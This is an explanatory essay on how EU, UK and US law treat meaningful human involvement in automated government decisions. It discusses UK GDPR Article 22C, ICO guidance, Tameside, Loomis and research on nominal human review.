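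Article 22D lets a government minister define, with Parliament's approval, which situations count as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to decide whether a quick check is enough.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore falls outside the rule if an officer had that opportunity, even if the officer never opened the file. This tests for nominal discretion, while "meaningful human involvement" is closer to a test of effective discretion. Parliament used both tests in one section of the Act, so it evidently understood the difference.

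The ICO explains what it considers meaningful in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

A person should be meaningfully involved in every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of that person's part in it. The UK Information Commissioner's Office says occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. It also says that a person who only enters data for the system to process doesn't make the decision human. By that standard, Australia's aged-care assessors, who enter the answers but can't change the result, would probably not count as decision-makers.

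This guidance is still a draft. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed in May 2026, and the ICO planned to publish a final version that summer, followed by a statutory code that is not due to take effect until 2027. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

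Even a clear definition would leave a gap. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Article 22C doesn't protect people when a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Suppose a program refuses one woman's housing claim by itself. An officer reads another woman's file, then follows the program's advice to refuse her claim. Only the first woman can use the Article 22C safeguards, though the program may have caused both refusals.

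The second woman has other rights. Shoosmiths notes that people can object when a public authority uses their data for a public task, and the authority must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for a legal claim. She may also be able to appeal against the refusal. But she first has to know that a program was used, and Article 22C won't help her find out.

British authorities still have a reason to add a human reviewer if they don't want to provide the four safeguards. Shoosmiths also argues that the old incentive to add one is gone because authorities can now lawfully automate more decisions, but that is true only of the incentive the prohibition created.

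### An officer who approves 98% of proposals

Suppose a council officer reviews a program's proposals to grant or refuse housing support. She spends two minutes on each and accepts 98% of them. In a seven-hour day she would review 210 proposals and change about four.

Neither the EU nor Britain sets a maximum approval rate or a minimum time per case. In the EU, the official's decisions could count as automated if her involvement is only token, or if she thinks about each case but relies so heavily on the program that its proposal is in effect the decision. In Britain, the main question is whether she was meaningfully involved in each case.

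The four changes show that she has some power to change the result, but they aren't evidence that she considered the other 206 cases. The average of two minutes per case isn't much evidence either, because she could be spending 20 seconds on each of 190 cases and about 18 minutes on each of the remaining 20. Under the ICO's view of spot checks, the 190 might count as automated decisions and the 20 as human ones, even though the same officer approved them all.

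The table gives the likely result for four possible audit findings. These are predictions, because no court has ruled on these exact facts.

| What the audit finds | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| She reads each short file, and decides almost all cases the same way when she can't see the proposal | Probably human | Probably human |
| She reads each file, but gives way whenever the program disagrees with her | The proposal may itself be the decision | Unclear, because she reviews the case but doesn't affect the result |
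| She reads only files that look unusual | Probably automated for the rest | Probably automated for the rest |
| She needs approval for every change, and managers almost never give it | Probably automated | Probably automated |

If the decisions are automated, a council in the EU would normally need a law that authorises them and provides safeguards. A British council could usually keep making them if it gave applicants the four safeguards. If the program used health data, for instance to assess a disabled person's housing needs, the stricter rules in Article 22B would apply.

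To tell the first two rows apart, the council would have to hide the proposals from the officer in a sample of cases and see what the officer decided. In its draft, the ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved. But a note saying "reviewed and agreed" would look the same in both situations, so a council could have complete records and still not know whether its officer had any influence.

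### Duties that apply to human decisions

British public law has other rules that apply even if the officer's involvement is meaningful. One is that an official must take reasonable steps to get the information she needs to answer the question she is legally required to decide. This rule comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with an earlier plan to replace them. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. In the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, Lord Diplock found that the minister had not properly checked whether the council could manage without the teachers' cooperation.

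Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more the authority relies on the system, the more it should know about it. If a council's officer approved 98% of the program's proposals, the council would need better evidence that the program works than if she often disagreed with it. This requirement would fill part of the gap in Article 22C, because it would apply whether or not a human was meaningfully involved.

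Courts usually let a public authority decide how far to investigate before making a decision. They step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, as judges explained in a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III. They don't step in just because further checks would have been sensible. A council that had read the supplier's accuracy figures for a recommendation system might therefore win a legal challenge, even if nobody had tested the system on local residents.

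The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can become stricter by itself, because information about a system's reliability matters more when the authority relies heavily on it. Craig's approach would give applicants a better chance in court, but under Huq's, judges would not have to create a new test. Huq is proposing how courts should apply *Tameside*, so officials can't yet assume that judges will agree.

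Another rule forbids officials to "fetter" their discretion, which means treating a policy as binding when the law tells them to decide each case. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a government department refused investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the policy because the department could still listen to anyone with something new to say.

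By the same reasoning, a council could normally follow a program's proposals but could not order its staff to accept every one. A manager who put such an order in writing would break this rule. A breach would be harder to prove if staff had no time to disagree, and our officer's four changes a day would help the council's defence. Parliament could also remove the discretion, as the Australian government did for its aged-care assessors, and the rule against fettering discretion would then no longer apply.

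### State v. Loomis and American law

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge could use a risk score in sentencing. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A report for the judge included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, that rated him as high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to prison.

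Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company kept its method secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. He had a right to a sentence based on his own case, but the tool compared him with groups of other offenders. It also took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, even if he couldn't see how the tool weighed them. The judges accepted that using sex could make the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that it had affected his sentence. The score was only one of several considerations, and the sentencing judge had said he would have passed the same sentence without it.

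But the court limited what judges could do with such scores. A judge may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS score must warn the judge about the tool's limits, including the following:

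- The company doesn't disclose how the tool weighs different factors.
- The score identifies groups of high-risk offenders and can't single out a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as higher risk too often.
- The tool compared defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.

The reasoning is weakest where it relies on the judge's own account. A judge can sincerely believe that the score made no difference and be wrong. Green and Chen's participants seemed to be wrong about how scores changed the weight they gave to risk. The duty to give independent reasons doesn't solve this, because a judge who has seen "high risk" can usually find something else in the file to support a long sentence.

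*Loomis* and the SCHUFA ruling both depend on whether a score settles the outcome, but the courts relied on different evidence. The Wisconsin court accepted the sentencing judge's explanation of the sentence. The European court looked at what usually happened to people with low scores. The European approach is better at detecting heavy reliance on a score, though a court using it can mistake agreement with the score for influence. The Wisconsin approach will miss any influence that judges don't notice or don't admit.

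The 2025 White House policy on AI sets a more recent rule for American federal agencies. When a system's output is a principal basis for an important decision, the agency must provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The policy doesn't bind state courts, so it wouldn't have helped Loomis. It also lets agencies decide whether their own systems fall under the rule, as Homeland Security has done.

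A reviewer who is in no position to object can also satisfy a requirement for human oversight. The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that reviewers may lack the information, expertise, time or support to challenge a system. It recommends naming officials with the power to suspend the system or require further review. That would help when a tool makes the same mistake in thousands of cases, because an officer who sees one file at a time may never notice the pattern.

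### Whether oversight rules protect flawed tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that most people can't spot and correct a system's mistakes as the policies expect. He argues that the policies also make matters worse, because agencies can defend a flawed tool by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that human.

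Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. An agency with a tool like our council's would have to test whether officers catch wrong proposals in two minutes.

People do sometimes resist a system's mistakes, as the staff of the child-maltreatment hotline did. This suggests that oversight can work under some conditions, though it may have little bearing on an officer who sees only a summary on a screen. The evidence Green demands would help agencies find out which conditions those are.

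Agencies also probably wouldn't give up a flawed tool if the law stopped requiring a reviewer. Some would drop the reviewer and keep the tool, as British authorities can now do in many cases. Even an officer who corrects four mistakes a day is better than nobody, if her changes are usually right and the agency doesn't use her as an excuse to avoid testing the tool. Green's criticism applies mainly to agencies that use reviewers as such an excuse.

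Public approval also has weaknesses. Australia put the rules of its aged-care algorithm into law, yet a Senate committee heard that nobody had trialled it before launch. Legislators can approve a bad tool as easily as an officer can, and they review it only once. The evidence requirement therefore seems the more valuable half of Green's proposal.

### What the public thinks of a human reviewer

Research on public opinion supports Green's fear that a reviewer can make a system look better than it is. People tend to think machines' decisions are less fair than judges'. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human reviewer changes this. Its two experiments, with 7,651 participants, described sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and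 had the final say.

Adding the reviewer removed the fairness gap, even when the reviewer barely scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed process seem legitimate.

This makes public pressure less likely to keep officials attentive. If people think a two-minute review is as fair as a careful one, an agency gains little public approval by paying for the careful one, and it might even lose some if longer reviews cause delays. The regulators' more detailed tests therefore matter because they require careful review, which the public may not demand.

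The experiments don't show that people are wrong to value a reviewer. People may want someone to take responsibility for the decision, or somebody to complain to, and even a hurried officer provides some of that. The participants were also judging other people's cases, and someone who has just lost her own housing support might care much more about whether the officer read her file.
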